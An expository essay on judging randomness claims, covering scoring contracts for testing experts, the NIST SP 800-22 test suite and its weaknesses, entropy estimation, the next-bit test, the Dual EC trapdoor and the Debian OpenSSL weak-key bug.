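Suppose Alice offers Bob a contract on a single bit. Bob pays 75 cents, announces a probability that the bit will be 1, and gets back $1 minus the squared difference between his probability and the bit. If Bob knows the true probability, he expects a profit unless it is exactly one half, in which case he breaks even. If he doesn't know it, he can say 50% and get exactly 75 cents back, whatever the bit is. Raising the fee to 80 cents would deter an ignorant Bob, but also an expert who knows that the source is fair.

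Bob may not want to learn the true probability. If he paid a cent to find it out and it turned out to be one half, he would lose the cent, while saying 50% without finding out costs him nothing. Olszewski and Sandroni show that the same holds for verification contracts in general, however cheap the information is.

Some refutation contracts do work. The simplest uses Popper's swans, with 1 for a white swan and 0 for any other colour. Alice pays Bob, say, 10 cents for any theory. She then uses the theory to choose a number m so large that, if the theory is true, the chance of seeing m or more white swans and then one of another colour is at most 5%. If that happens, Bob pays her $1. An informed Bob expects to gain at least 5 cents. An ignorant Bob can choose his theory at random, but however he does so, there is some number that m will almost certainly fall below. If the first non-white swan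 appears only after that many white ones, he will almost certainly have to pay the $1. He can't protect himself against every such sequence, so he refuses the contract.

This depends on Bob fearing a very unlikely outcome. Suppose he announces that each bit of a box will be 1 with probability 99%. Then m is 299, so he pays only if the box starts with at least 299 ones and later prints a zero. With any box a buyer would consider, he would keep his 10 cents even though his theory is absurd. Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge as a weakness that an ignorant expert fails only on sequences of this kind.

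For the contract to work, Bob must also care about a distant fine as much as an immediate one. *Contracts and uncertainty* proves that no contract can separate the two types if payments are bounded and Bob discounts the future. Suppose money loses 1% of its value to him for every bit he waits. The $1 fine can't fall due before bit 300, so it is worth less than 5 cents to him today. He has already received 10 cents, so he comes out ahead even in the worst case.

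Other tests are more demanding. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs one that an ignorant expert fails on a much larger set of sequences, however he randomises. But the set is large in a topological sense, and a fair coin can have probability zero of producing any sequence in such a set. Dekel and Feinberg's earlier test relies on the continuum hypothesis, which standard mathematics can neither prove nor disprove. If Bob's theory is that every bit has probability one half, no calculation can determine whether he owes the fine.

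### How pessimistic is an ignorant expert?

Assuming that guessers are extremely pessimistic strengthens the result about falsifiable theories, because if the most pessimistic guesser accepts Alice's offer, more optimistic ones will too. But it weakens the case for the swan contract, which only extremely pessimistic guessers refuse.

A guesser with ordinary credences would accept the swan contract. He can average the theories he considers possible, weighted by his credence in each, and announce the result. He believes those probabilities are right, and the contract offers a gain to anyone who announces the right probabilities. The same argument applies to every contract that all informed experts would accept, so such a contract can deter only a guesser who has no credences about which theory is right.

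Pessimistic people may also not see randomising as protection. Dominiak and Schnedler found that people who were averse to unknown odds were no keener on randomising than others, and that some of them seemed to dislike it. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021) paid people for one randomly selected decision out of several. The random selection can serve as a hedge for someone who considers all the decisions together, as about half of those averse to unknown odds did.

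A fine might therefore deter some guessers who haven't thought of randomising, but not a seller who knows Olszewski and Sandroni's work. Ambiguity aversion doesn't seem to be just confusion, because in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2024), a clearer explanation of the situation moved people's choices towards it.

### An expert who can learn more

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) replied in *Redeeming Falsifiability?* that demanding falsifiable theories can identify worthless ones if the informed expert can acquire more information. The urn suggests why this could help. Suppose an informed Bob can find out one colour that the next ball won't be. He can name it without risk, even if all ten colours are equally common. Alice can raise the fine to $12, and an ignorant Bob without this information will refuse.

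Alice can also screen out the ignorant if she knows something about the urn herself. Suppose she knows that some colour makes up at most 5% of the balls, but not which colour, and she sets the fine at $15. An informed Bob expects to gain at least 25 cents, while an ignorant Bob who picks at random expects to lose 50 cents. The contract now works without any extra learning, because Alice has excluded urns in which all the colours are about equally common. Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2011), in *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued*, also screened out the ignorant by assuming gaps of this sort in the set of possible distributions, according to Barreras and Riascos (2019) in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*. A buyer who hopes that a box is fair can't reasonably make Alice's assumption, because it rules out a fair box.

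### A seller who vouches for a box

The theory that the box is fair is not falsifiable in Olszewski and Sandroni's sense, because it gives every finite string a positive probability. Under Alice's original contract, a seller who truthfully said the box was fair would earn nothing. To qualify, he would have to declare some string impossible, and he would be no better than a guesser at choosing one.

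Suppose the buyer pays a seller $1 to name a three-bit string that the box won't print next, and fines the seller $10 if the box prints it. There are eight possible strings, so a seller who knows that the box is fair expects to lose 25 cents, as does a guesser who picks at random. But a seller with a copy of a prewritten tape knows seven strings that won't appear and earns $1 every time. The fine therefore deters the honest seller as well as guessers, while the contract attracts the seller with the tape, whom the buyer should fear most.

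*Claim Validation* (2014) shows that a tester can catch false experts if the experts must accept general claims once there is enough evidence for them. This requirement causes a similar problem for fairness, because a seller who says the generator is fair could not meet it. Even after a million zeros, his theory still gives the next bit a 50% chance of being 1.

A seller's willingness to risk a huge fine may be little evidence that he knows the generator. A seller who is guessing can draw a 40-bit string at random and promise to pay $1 million if the next 40 bits match it. On average, that promise costs him less than a ten-thousandth of a cent, however the generator works.

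The buyer can do better by not letting the seller choose the theory. Suppose she pays $1 to a seller who says "fair", and fines him $50 if the output fails an agreed test that a fair source fails 1% of the time. Failing the test doesn't strictly falsify fairness, so the buyer relies on Cournot's principle that unlikely events won't happen. A seller who knows the box is fair expects to gain 50 cents. A pessimistic guesser sees a possible loss of $49, which he can't reduce by randomising over other theories. A guesser who decides by expected gain accepts only if he thinks the chance of failing is 2% or less.

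This doesn't contradict Olszewski and Sandroni. They require a contract that every informed expert accepts, including one who knows the source is biased, but this buyer is willing to turn that expert away.

The seller's acceptance shows only that he expects the box to pass. He may have run the same test on it a hundred times and know nothing else about it, or he may have written the tape himself. If a payment rule depends only on the printout and attracts the seller of a fair box, it will also attract a seller who can choose the tape. The seller of a fair box can expect the average payment over all possible strings, and at least one string must pay that much or more, so the other seller can put that string on the tape.

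Olszewski and Peski, in *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, suggest that the buyer may not need to find out whether the seller knows the generator. In their contracts, she acts on an expert's forecasts for a grace period and dismisses him if her average payoff falls below what she would have earned without him. If both sides are infinitely patient, she does almost as well as she could with an honest expert, and hardly worse than with none. But she has to see how each decision turned out, and someone who uses the generator to make secret keys may never learn that a thief has predicted them.

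### Inviting a rival

Comparing two experts is easier than judging one, as *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) notes in its review of this research. Barreras and Riascos propose paying each expert a small bonus plus an amount based on how far his forecast outscores his rival's under the squared-error rule.

Suppose an expert thinks the chance of a 1 could be either 50% or 60%, each point of score is worth $1,000, and the bonus is $4. If he knew the true chance, he would expect at least $4. If he doesn't, his safest forecast is 55%, but he still expects to lose $1 if his rival knows the truth, so a pessimist refuses. The method works even with a single bit of data, but it fails if two ignorant experts collect the bonus by agreeing on the same forecast, and 50% is an obvious choice for a random generator.

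The buyer could use the same contract to look for hidden predictability. If the seller says 50% for every bit and a rival who knows the seed predicts each one correctly, the rival gains half a point per bit, before the bonus. But this works only if the rival comes forward, and someone who can predict other people's secret keys may earn more by keeping quiet.

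## What does it show when a generator passes a test suite?

In the last section, the buyer fined the seller if the box failed an agreed test. Many sellers advertise, without such an agreement, that their generator has passed a *test suite*, a fixed collection of statistical tests. Each test checks a long printout for one kind of pattern and gives a p-value, and the generator passes if the p-value isn't too small.

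### From four tests to fifteen

The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed four tests for random digits in the late 1930s. The frequency test counts how often each digit appears, and the serial test does the same for pairs of digits. The poker test sorts groups of digits by their repeats, like hands of cards, and the gap test measures how long a digit takes to come up again. The RAND Corporation used very similar tests on the digits it generated electronically in 1947 and later published as *A Million Random Digits*. Saarinen (2022) recounts in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests* that RAND did the testing with electromechanical IBM machines. Essentially the same four tests entered a US standard for cryptographic equipment in 1994, and NIST removed them in 2001.

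Cheap computing allowed stranger tests. In 1995 George Marsaglia published Diehard, a suite of fifteen tests, on a CD-ROM of random numbers. One test uses the generator's output to park round cars in a square 100 units wide, and rejects any car that would overlap one already parked. A fair generator parks 3,523 cars on average in 12,000 attempts, with a standard deviation of about 22. Another test simulates 200,000 games of craps and counts the wins. Diehard's users could not change the settings or add tests, so in 2007 Pierre L'Ecuyer and Richard Simard released TestU01, a library that allows both.

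Sellers of cryptographic generators probably quote NIST's SP 800-22 test suite more often than any other. NIST first published it in 2000 and last revised it in 2010. It has 15 tests, typically run on a million bits at a time. China's standard GM/T 0005-2012 contains a very similar set.

### Three of the tests

The **frequency test** compares the number of ones with the number of zeros. If S is the difference between them and n is the number of bits, the p-value is

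erfc(|S| / √(2n)),

where erfc is a standard function that here gives the probability, under a bell curve, of a difference at least this large in either direction. Rukhin and colleagues work through the string 1011010101, which has six ones and four zeros. S is 2, so the p-value is erfc(2/√20), or 0.527. (Ten bits are too few for the bell curve to be accurate, and an exact count gives 0.754, but with a million bits the error is negligible.) At the 1% level, a million bits pass if they contain between about 498,700 and 501,300 ones. A coin with a 50.1% chance of heads would pass about 72% of the time.

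The **runs test**, which Fitelson and Osherson criticised with their hails and teads, counts the runs in the printout. The string 1001101011 has seven runs: 1, 00, 11, 0, 1, 0 and 11. If a share q of the n bits are ones, the expected number of runs is about 2nq(1 − q), which is 4.8 for this string. The p-value for seven runs is 0.147, so the string passes. A million fair bits should have about 500,000 runs, with a standard deviation of 500. The alternating box from earlier sections produces a million runs, which is 1,000 standard deviations too many, so it fails. The contest's forgers, who avoided long runs, would also fail if they wrote enough bits.

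The **linear complexity test** measures the length of the shortest *shift register* that could produce the printout. A shift register is a simple circuit that stores the last few bits and makes the next one by adding some of them together, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. For example, in the string 1101011110001, each bit from the fifth onwards is the sum of the bits three and four places before it, so the fifth bit is 1 + 1 = 0 and the sixth is 1 + 0 = 1. A register that stores four bits can therefore produce all 13, and no shorter one can. For random 13-bit strings, the shortest register stores about 6.8 bits on average.

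To test a million bits, the software can divide them into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 bits and use the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm to find the shortest register for each block. If the source is fair, about half the blocks should need a register of exactly 500 bits, a quarter should need 501 and an eighth should need 499. Rukhin and colleagues report that in the first million binary digits of the constant e, 501 blocks needed 500 bits, 258 needed 501 and 116 needed 499. The p-value is 0.845, so e passes the test.

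The table shows how the three tests would usually judge a million bits from four sources.

| Source | Frequency | Runs | Linear complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating box | pass | fail | fail |
| Independent tosses, 51% ones | fail | not run | pass |
| 127-bit shift register | pass | pass | fail |
| Binary digits of e | pass | pass | pass |

The software skips the runs test if the share of ones is too far from one half. Of the remaining tests, some count particular short patterns, one looks for periodic repetition, and several treat the bits as steps left or right and check how far the walk gets from its starting point.

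Each test can miss even the fault it targets. The linear complexity test uses blocks of at most 5,000 bits, so a register that stores more than 5,000 bits will very probably pass. Yet Saarinen points out that a plain shift register is insecure at any length, because its rule is linear and an observer can solve for its contents with ordinary algebra. The observer needs about twice as many output bits as the register stores.

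### How many failures should a fair source have?

At the 1% level, a fair source fails each test about once in 100 tries. If the 15 tests were independent, it would fail at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. They are not independent, since several detect the same faults, but a bigger problem is that some tests give more than one p-value. The test that searches for short patterns without overlaps can produce 148, one for each pattern. If those were independent, a fair source would get at least one p-value below 0.01 about 77% of the time. A buyer who rejects a generator because of one failure will therefore reject most fair ones.

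Testers usually deal with this by testing many streams of bits and checking that about 99% of them pass each test. They also check that the p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, as they should be for a fair source.

Too few failures can also signal a problem. Among 1,000 streams from a fair source, about ten should fail a given test, and the probability that none do is about 1 in 23,000. A perfect record therefore suggests that somebody discarded the failures, or that the output is more evenly balanced than chance would make it. For example, a generator that shuffled 500,000 zeros and 500,000 ones for each stream would get a p-value of exactly 1 on the frequency test every time. With only 100 streams, though, a fair source has about a 37% chance of no failures on a given test, so a perfect record is only weak evidence of a problem.

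Rukhin and colleagues correctly write in the manual that some failures are to be expected, and that no finite set of tests is complete because there are infinitely many possible patterns. But they also write that a sequence with a p-value of at least 0.01 "would be considered to be random with a confidence of 99 %". This makes the common mistake of treating a test's error rate as the probability that the source is fair.

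### Weak generators that pass

An appendix to the manual describes several "reference" pseudorandom generators, apparently for trying out the suite. Saarinen examined them and concluded that none is secure, although many pass the tests.

One generator squares a number, divides the result by a fixed 512-bit prime p and keeps the remainder. It outputs the remainder as a block of 512 bits, then repeats the process on that remainder to make the next block. Anyone who sees one block and knows p can calculate all the later ones.

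The blocks are also more likely to start with a 0 than a 1. The remainder is always less than p, which is about 0.596 times 2⁵¹². A block starts with a 1 only if the remainder is at least half of 2⁵¹², which happens about 16% of the time. Saarinen reports that the suite does not seem to detect this bias.

Such a large bias can escape notice because the frequency test counts the biased bits together with all the others. A million bits contain 1,953 blocks. The first bits of those blocks include about 313 ones, where a fair source would give about 977, a shortfall of 30 standard deviations. The next few bits of each block are biased the same way, but more weakly, and the whole stream is about 1,100 ones short. For a million bits, that is only 2.2 standard deviations, so such a stream will pass the test about two times in three. A tester who compared the pass rate over hundreds of streams ought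 to notice the bias, but one who ran a single stream probably would not.

Another reference generator produces each 512-bit block by cubing the previous block and keeping the last 512 bits of the result. The last few bits of a product depend only on the last few bits of the numbers multiplied, so the last byte (eight bits) of each block depends only on the last byte of the block before, and as a result it returns to the same value every 16 blocks. A block is 64 bytes long, so one byte in every 64 is an exact copy of the byte 1,024 places earlier. Saarinen thinks a statistical test should be able to detect this, but finds that the suite doesn't. If the gambler from an earlier section knew about the repetition, she could stake everything on those eight bits alone and multiply her money by 256 with every block.

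We learn even less when a well-designed cryptographic algorithm passes. Saarinen notes that the output of such algorithms passes these tests even without a secret seed, and so without any security. If a seller runs one from a seed of all zeros, its output will still pass, but anyone who guesses the seed can generate the same bits.

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a box is fair, a 30% chance that it has a gross fault the suite would certainly catch, and a 20% chance that it is a good pseudorandom generator whose seed the seller has kept, which would let the seller predict its output. This last kind of box passes as often as a fair one. If the box passes, the buyer's probability of a gross fault falls to zero, and the other two rise in proportion, to 71% that the box is fair and 29% that the seller can predict it.

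### Good physical sources that fail

The suite can also err by rejecting a source that is hard to predict. A physical source whose independent bits are 1 with probability 51% produces about 10,000 more ones in a million bits than a fair source. That is a difference of 20 standard deviations, so the source fails the frequency test every time. Yet nobody can guess its next bit correctly more than 51% of the time, whatever they know about the earlier bits. It is far better than the squaring generator for making secret keys.

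According to Saarinen, good physical sources are generally not expected to produce uniform bits and would fail the suite. *Strengthening the No-Go Theorem for QRNGs* (2025) acknowledges that the raw bits from quantum devices are not statistically random either, and that engineers often even them out with a hash function, a scrambling algorithm. The hashed bits pass, but so would the hashed output of a counter. Evaluators who want to know how much real randomness a source provides therefore need to see the raw noise and understand how the device makes it (a later section discusses models of the source).

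### A manual under revision

Saarinen urged NIST to withdraw the manual, describing it as "not just irrelevant but actively harmful". By then NIST no longer used the suite to validate cryptographic generators, but companies and researchers still cited it as evidence of security. Saarinen gives the example of a 2020 paper on making random numbers by synthesising DNA. The paper used the tests as evidence that the method was suitable but did not assess how much randomness the process contained.

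NIST began reviewing the manual in August 2021 and decided in April 2022 to revise it instead of withdrawing it (NIST, 2022). The first of the revision's five aims is to clarify the suite's purpose, "in particular rejecting its use for assessing cryptographic random number generators". This is a striking change, since the manual's title describes the tests as being for cryptographic applications. However, Rukhin and colleagues had always warned in the abstract that testing could not replace *cryptanalysis*, the attempt to break a generator.

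More than four years later, the revision does not seem to have appeared. NIST said in 2022 that it had not started a draft. Its *Crypto Publication Review Project* page, last updated in May 2026, still lists the 2022 decision as the latest step, and its *News & Updates* page lists no draft up to 2 December 2026. NIST has continued other work on random generators, and in January 2026 it published a comparison of its newer standards for them with Germany's (NIST, 2026).

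*Testing the Tests* (Riesinger and Fuß, 2025) lists errors for the revisers to correct: imprecise probability constants, wrong example calculations, descriptions that don't match, and bugs in the official software. In the 2001 text, an example for the runs test gives 2/√100 as 0.02, when it should be 0.2.

Some errors in test suites have affected results. Kowalska, Fogliano and Garcia Coello (2022), in *On the revision of NIST 800-22 Test Suites*, report that their company's quantum generator kept failing the test that counts overlapping runs of ones. Only 72 of 100 streams passed, and the minimum was 95. The team then tried AES-256, a standard encryption algorithm that NIST approves for generating random bits, and only 75 streams passed. The fault was in NIST's code, which set the correct probabilities for fair bits and then overwrote them with an older approximation. After the team removed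 five lines, AES-256 passed with 99 streams and their own generator with 100.

The error had gone unnoticed partly because it hardly matters for streams of a million bits, whereas theirs had 80 million. A p-value is only as accurate as the calculation of what a fair source would do, and the longer the stream, the smaller the error in that calculation that can produce a false failure. A tester can guard against this by running a trusted generator through the same software, as they did.

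The 2001 edition had a sixteenth test, based on compression, which later editions dropped. It had a similar weakness. No known theory gave the exact range of results for fair bits, so Rukhin and colleagues estimated that range by running a pseudorandom generator. The digits of e, which had comfortably passed the linear complexity test, failed this one with a p-value of 0.0006.

### What the suites are good for

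The suites are still useful for detecting serious faults. A circuit that gets stuck on one value, heavily favours ones or picks up a regular hum from the power supply will fail within seconds, and the buyer can run the tests without knowing anything about the circuit. If a generator fails badly and repeatedly while a trusted generator passes on the same software, the buyer has very strong evidence that the failing generator is not fair.

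Saarinen is less convinced that test suites are a good way to find programming errors in a pseudorandom generator, because a faulty program's output can easily be balanced enough to pass. A better check is to run the program from a published seed and compare the result with the published output for that seed, because a single wrong bit reveals a mistake. The buyer must be able to choose the seed, so this check can't be done with only a printout.

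The suites are most useful for simulation, which the early tests were designed for. A physicist simulating particle collisions needs numbers that give the right averages, and no opponent is trying to guess them. Predictable output can even help, because another researcher with the same program and seed can repeat the calculation exactly.

A generator's numbers can look evenly spread one at a time even when groups of them are not. IBM's generator RANDU, which scientists used widely in the 1960s and 1970s, made each number by multiplying the previous one by 65,539 and keeping the remainder after division by 2³¹. With this multiplier, every number equals six times the previous one minus nine times the one before that, plus or minus a multiple of 2³¹. If a simulation uses three numbers at a time as the coordinates of a point in a cube, all the points fall on 15 parallel planes, and most of the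 cube stays empty. A test of triples easily detects this.

Even in simulation, the buyer should choose tests that resemble the intended use. A generator that passes 15 general tests may still have a pattern that affects one calculation, so a cautious researcher repeats important results with a different type of generator.

### Predictors as tests

A tester can also write a program that guesses each bit from the earlier ones, then count how often it is right. If it guesses 50.5% of a million bits correctly, its score is 10 standard deviations above what chance would give on average. As with the gambler's bets, the program must make each guess before it sees the bit.

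This approach is more general than it looks. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) presents the computer scientist Andrew Yao's argument that any program that can tell a generator's output from fair bits can be converted into one that predicts some next bit better than chance. The next section discusses this argument.

NIST uses predictors in SP 800-90B, its 2018 standard for physical sources. *Quantum Random Number Generator (QRNG)* (2025) explains that the aim is to estimate how much *entropy*, or randomness measured in bits, the output contains. For secret keys, the measure that matters is *min-entropy*, which is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the best possible guess is right. A fair bit has a min-entropy of 1, a bit that someone can guess 51% of the time has 0.97, and one that someone can guess 60% of the time has 0.74.

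The standard's software runs several estimators and takes the lowest result. Four of them are predictors that guess each value in turn. One guesses the most common recent value, and another guesses the value that appeared a fixed number of positions earlier. The other two look up what followed the last few values when they occurred before. Three of the four try several versions of their rule at once and follow whichever has done best so far.

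An entropy estimate suits physical sources much better than a pass-or-fail test of fairness. The source with 51% ones, which SP 800-22 rejects every time, is rated at nearly a full bit of entropy per bit, and the engineer can make up the small shortfall by collecting a few more bits. But the estimators find only the patterns they are designed to detect. The predictor that checks for repeats goes back at most 128 values, so it would miss the cubing generator's byte, which repeats after 1,024 values. The estimators also can't measure entropy in processed output. If the seller hashes the bits first, every predictor will do about as badly as it would on a fair source, even if the original source had no randomness.

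In recent work, the predictor is often a neural network that finds its own patterns. *Strengthening the No-Go Theorem for QRNGs* trained one to predict the next bit of both quantum and pseudorandom generators, to see whether machine learning could tell them apart. *AI-Hybrid TRNG* (2025) tested a new generator with tests adapted from SP 800-22 and a prediction test, in which a simulated attacker sees half of a block of output and tries to guess each bit of the other half.

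*Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026) reports that a deep learning model predicted the Mersenne Twister with high accuracy after training on a large dataset. The Mersenne Twister is one of the most widely used pseudorandom generators for simulation, and Python's standard random-number functions use it. Its rule is linear, like a shift register's, but it stores 19,937 bits, far more than the 5,000 bits in each block of NIST's linear complexity test.

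The result demonstrates that a learned predictor can succeed on a generator that passes a standard test suite. It is less impressive as an attack, because anyone who knows the algorithm can recover the Mersenne Twister's full internal state from 624 consecutive 32-bit outputs and then predict every later output exactly, with no training. So a network's failure to predict a generator is weak evidence that nobody can predict it.

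## How can output pass every test and still be predictable to someone?

Even a very small generator can have perfectly even counts and be completely predictable. Start with any whole number x from 0 to 15. To get the next number, multiply x by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after division by 16. Starting from 0, this gives

0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9

and then 0 again. Each number appears exactly once per cycle. If the generator prints each one as four bits, a full cycle contains 32 zeros and 32 ones. Anyone who knows the rule can name the next number with certainty.

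A tester would soon detect the pattern in this generator's output, because even and odd numbers alternate and only 16 of the 256 possible pairs of neighbours ever occur. An observer who suspects a rule of the form "multiply by a, then add c" can work it out from three consecutive numbers, such as 0, 3 and 2. Since 0 leads to 3, c must be 3. Since 3 leads to 2, 3a + 3 must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 16, and the only value of a from 0 to 15 that fits is 5.

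The output of a good pseudorandom generator must be predictable to anyone who has the seed and unpredictable to everyone else. Manuel Blum, Silvio Micali and Andrew Yao defined this requirement precisely in the early 1980s.

### The next-bit test

Suppose a generator stretches a secret, randomly chosen seed into a long string of bits. An opponent who knows the program but not the seed sees the bits so far and guesses the next one. The generator passes the *next-bit test* if no efficient program can guess the next bit right noticeably more than half the time, at any position.

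A program is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length, such as its cube. An advantage over guessing is too small to notice if it shrinks, as the seed gets longer, faster than 1 divided by every such power.

The limit on running time is necessary because an opponent with unlimited time could try every seed until one reproduced the bits she had seen. At a trillion seeds per second, trying every 128-bit seed would take about 10¹⁹ years.

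Under a second definition, a generator's output is *computationally indistinguishable* from fair bits if every efficient test rejects it almost exactly as often as it rejects fair bits. This includes all the tests in the published suites and any others that someone could write and run in a reasonable time. Yao proved in 1982 that a generator meets this definition exactly when it passes the next-bit test, even though a predictor only guesses one bit and an efficient test can look for any pattern.

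### Why predicting and testing are equivalent

A program that predicts a generator's output can easily be turned into a test that the generator fails. Suppose the program guesses the 100th bit from the first 99 and is right 51% of the time. A tester can run it on the first 99 bits and check the guess. The guess will be right 51% of the time for the generator and 50% of the time for a fair source, so this check tells them apart.

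For the other direction, suppose a test flags 60% of the generator's 1,000-bit strings as coming from the generator, but only 50% of fair ones. Now take mixed strings that start with bits from the generator and finish with fair tosses. The test flags 50% of them when they contain no generator bits and 60% when they contain 1,000. Replacing the tosses with generator bits one at a time takes 1,000 steps, so at least one step must raise the rate by 0.01 percentage points or more.

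Suppose this happens at the 400th bit. The two kinds of mixed string then differ only in whether bit 400 comes from the generator or from a coin toss. To predict that bit, a predictor takes the generator's first 399 bits, tosses a coin for a provisional guess, fills the remaining 600 places with more tosses and runs the test. If the test outputs "generator", the predictor keeps the guess, and otherwise switches it. The test outputs "generator" slightly more often when the guess is right, so the prediction is correct at least 50.01% of the time.

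This advantage is so small that a tester would need about 100 million predictions for it to stand out from chance by two standard deviations. It still counts under the definition because it is only 1,000 times smaller than the original test's advantage.

A tester could therefore skip the tests based on poker hands and parked cars and search only for predictors. The theorem doesn't make that search easier, though, because nobody can try every efficient program. A test suite tries a few dozen, and as the previous section showed, a generator can pass SP 800-22 even though each block of its output reveals the next.

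### What the theorem takes for granted

The opponent in these definitions doesn't have the seed, so "unpredictable" here always means unpredictable to people without it.

Nobody has proved that any generator passes the next-bit test. An opponent can quickly check whether a given seed produces a given string. If P equals NP, which roughly means that every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly, the opponent could also quickly find a seed that fits the output. So a proof that some generator passes the test would also prove that P and NP differ, which is still an open question.

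Cryptographers have shown that good generators exist if and only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes seems to be an example, since nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. The case for any particular generator depends on assumptions like this one and on skilled people having tried and failed to break it.

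### A cipher with a second key-holder

One common way to build a generator is to take a strong cipher such as AES, choose a secret key as the seed, encrypt the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and output the results. If a statistical test rejected this output noticeably more often than it rejected fair bits, the test would be an attack on AES. Cryptographers have looked for practical attacks on the full cipher for about 25 years without finding one, so a seller can safely expect the output to pass.

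If the seller keeps a copy of the key, the test results don't change, but he can calculate all the past and future bits, in any order. To get the billionth block, he only has to encrypt the number assigned to it.

The buyer is in nearly the same position as with the prewritten tape in the section on betting odds, where every bet on the output had the same price whether or not the tape existed. The two cases differ slightly because AES turns different numbers into different 128-bit blocks, so no block repeats, whereas a fair source would probably start to repeat blocks after roughly 2⁶⁴ of them. That is about 300 million terabytes of output, far more than any practical test suite examines.

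### Dual EC: a secret in the constants

Even a buyer who ran the Dual EC generator herself, with her own secret seed, may not have avoided this problem. NIST proposed the generator for international use in 2006, according to *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013). Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a site where cryptographers collect results about the generator, adds that the standards bodies ANSI and ISO adopted it.

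Dual EC uses an *elliptic curve*, a set of points with a rule for adding any two to get another. Adding r copies of a point P gives the multiple rP. This is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to recover r from P and rP when the numbers are large. The standard fixes two points, P and Q. At each step, the generator takes an internal number r, outputs most of rQ, and uses rP to set its next state.

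The weakness is easier to see with ordinary multiplication, keeping remainders after division by 101. Let Q be 7 and P be 21, which is 3 times Q. If r is 10, the generator outputs 10 × 7 = 70, and its next state is 10 × 21 = 210, which leaves a remainder of 8. Someone who knows that P is 3 times Q can find that state without knowing r, because multiplying the output by 3 also gives 210, which leaves 8.

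With numbers this small, anyone can find the 3. On the real curve, a number e with P = eQ must exist, but finding it from P and Q seems infeasible. But someone who chose the points could know e by computing one point as a multiple of the other. Such a secret is called a *trapdoor*.

Shumow and Ferguson pointed this out in 2007 in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*. The generator drops 16 of the 256 bits that identify each output point, so an attacker must try 65,536 ways of filling them in, about half of which give a point on the curve. The attacker then uses the next two bytes of output to eliminate the wrong candidates. Shumow and Ferguson did not know e for the official points, so they tested the attack with a Q of their own. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the generator's internal state and so predict all later output.

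An attacker may be able to get those bytes by eavesdropping. When a browser opens a secure connection, the server sends it a random value that anyone listening can read. If the same generator then produces secret keys, the attacker can calculate them.

Shumow and Ferguson stressed that they were not accusing NIST of planting a back door. Nobody had explained how Q was chosen, so they couldn't tell whether the designer knew e. They suggested dropping more bits and generating a random Q for each copy of the generator. The standard explained how to generate new points, but Project Bullrun notes that it discouraged this and that products with their own points could not get official certification. As far as NIST's John Kelsey knew in 2013, nobody had used their own points. That September, amid allegations that the US National Security Agency had inserted a back door, the security company RSA told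 developers to stop using Dual EC, the default generator in its BSAFE software.

Tests of the output could have found a different fault. *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* mentions a small bias that researchers had described in early 2006. Dropping only 16 bits should leave some bias, because the number of ways to complete a block into a point on the curve varies slightly from block to block. That number is typically within a few hundred of 32,768, and blocks with more completions are slightly more likely. A tester who knows the curve can count the completions for both possible values of a block's last bit and guess the value with more, which would be right about 50.1% of the time. General test suites don't include a test like this.

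But the bias is the same whether or not anybody knows e. No test of the output could have shown that someone knew it, because the constants and the bits are identical either way. To find out, a tester would have needed e itself or a record of how the designers chose the points.

### Debian: too few seeds

The fault in Debian, a free version of the Linux operating system, was an accident. Many programs on Debian make their keys with a library called OpenSSL. A debugging tool had warned that the library was reading memory before anything had been stored there. Edge (2008), in *Debian vulnerability has widespread effects*, traces the warnings to two lines of code that looked almost identical. Debian's maintainer disabled both lines. Disabling one hardly mattered, but the other had added all the unpredictable input to the generator's internal pool, so the pool no longer received any.

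The faulty version entered Debian's development release on 17 September 2006. Luciano Bello discovered the problem, and Debian announced it on 13 May 2008. In *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator*, Weimer (2008) told users to replace every key they had made with the affected versions.

Only the process ID, a number the operating system assigns to each running program, still varied from run to run. The Debian Wiki counts 32,767 possible streams of output for each of three types of processor, or 98,301 in total. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009), in *When Private Keys are Public*, also allowed for differences in software version and settings, and found 294,912 possible keys of any given length. They say an attacker could generate them all in hours to days and then look up the secret half of any key on the list.

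A test suite run on one long stream would very probably have found nothing, because OpenSSL still scrambled the process ID thoroughly before producing any output. But with a list of the 98,301 streams, the gambler from an earlier section could have divided her dollar equally among them and repeatedly bet each share, including any winnings, on its stream's next bit. After 37 bits, the share on the correct stream alone would have been worth about $1.4 million.

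Comparing separate runs could have revealed the fault without a list, and nearly did. In *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024), a system administrator recalls noticing in 2007 that more than half of the new machines he had set up with the faulty release shared a single key. His installation script ran the same steps on each machine, so the key program usually got the same process ID. When he tried to reproduce the problem, the few extra commands he typed to investigate changed the ID and gave him a different key. He replaced the duplicates and moved on.

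In *How I Tripped Over the Debian Weak Keys Vulnerability* (2024), Matt Palmer recalls a similar mystery at the code-hosting site GitHub in early May 2008. Two users who did not know each other had the same key, and then another pair turned up with a different shared key. The users seemed to have nothing in common except that they used Debian or its relative Ubuntu.

If each run received one of 32,767 process IDs at random, about 214 runs would give an even chance of a repeat. With a properly seeded generator, a repeat would be practically impossible. But Linux normally assigned process IDs in order, so a tester who made 214 keys in a row on one machine would probably have seen no repeats. Making one key on each of a few identical new machines could have produced a repeat almost immediately.

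A weak key looks like any other unless someone checks it against the list, which may be partly why the problem lasted so long. Yilek and colleagues found weak keys on 751 of the more than 50,000 web servers they surveyed, and 30% of the servers vulnerable at the start were still vulnerable almost six months later. *16 years of CVE-2008-0166* (2024) reports that many systems for signing email still used weak keys in 2024.

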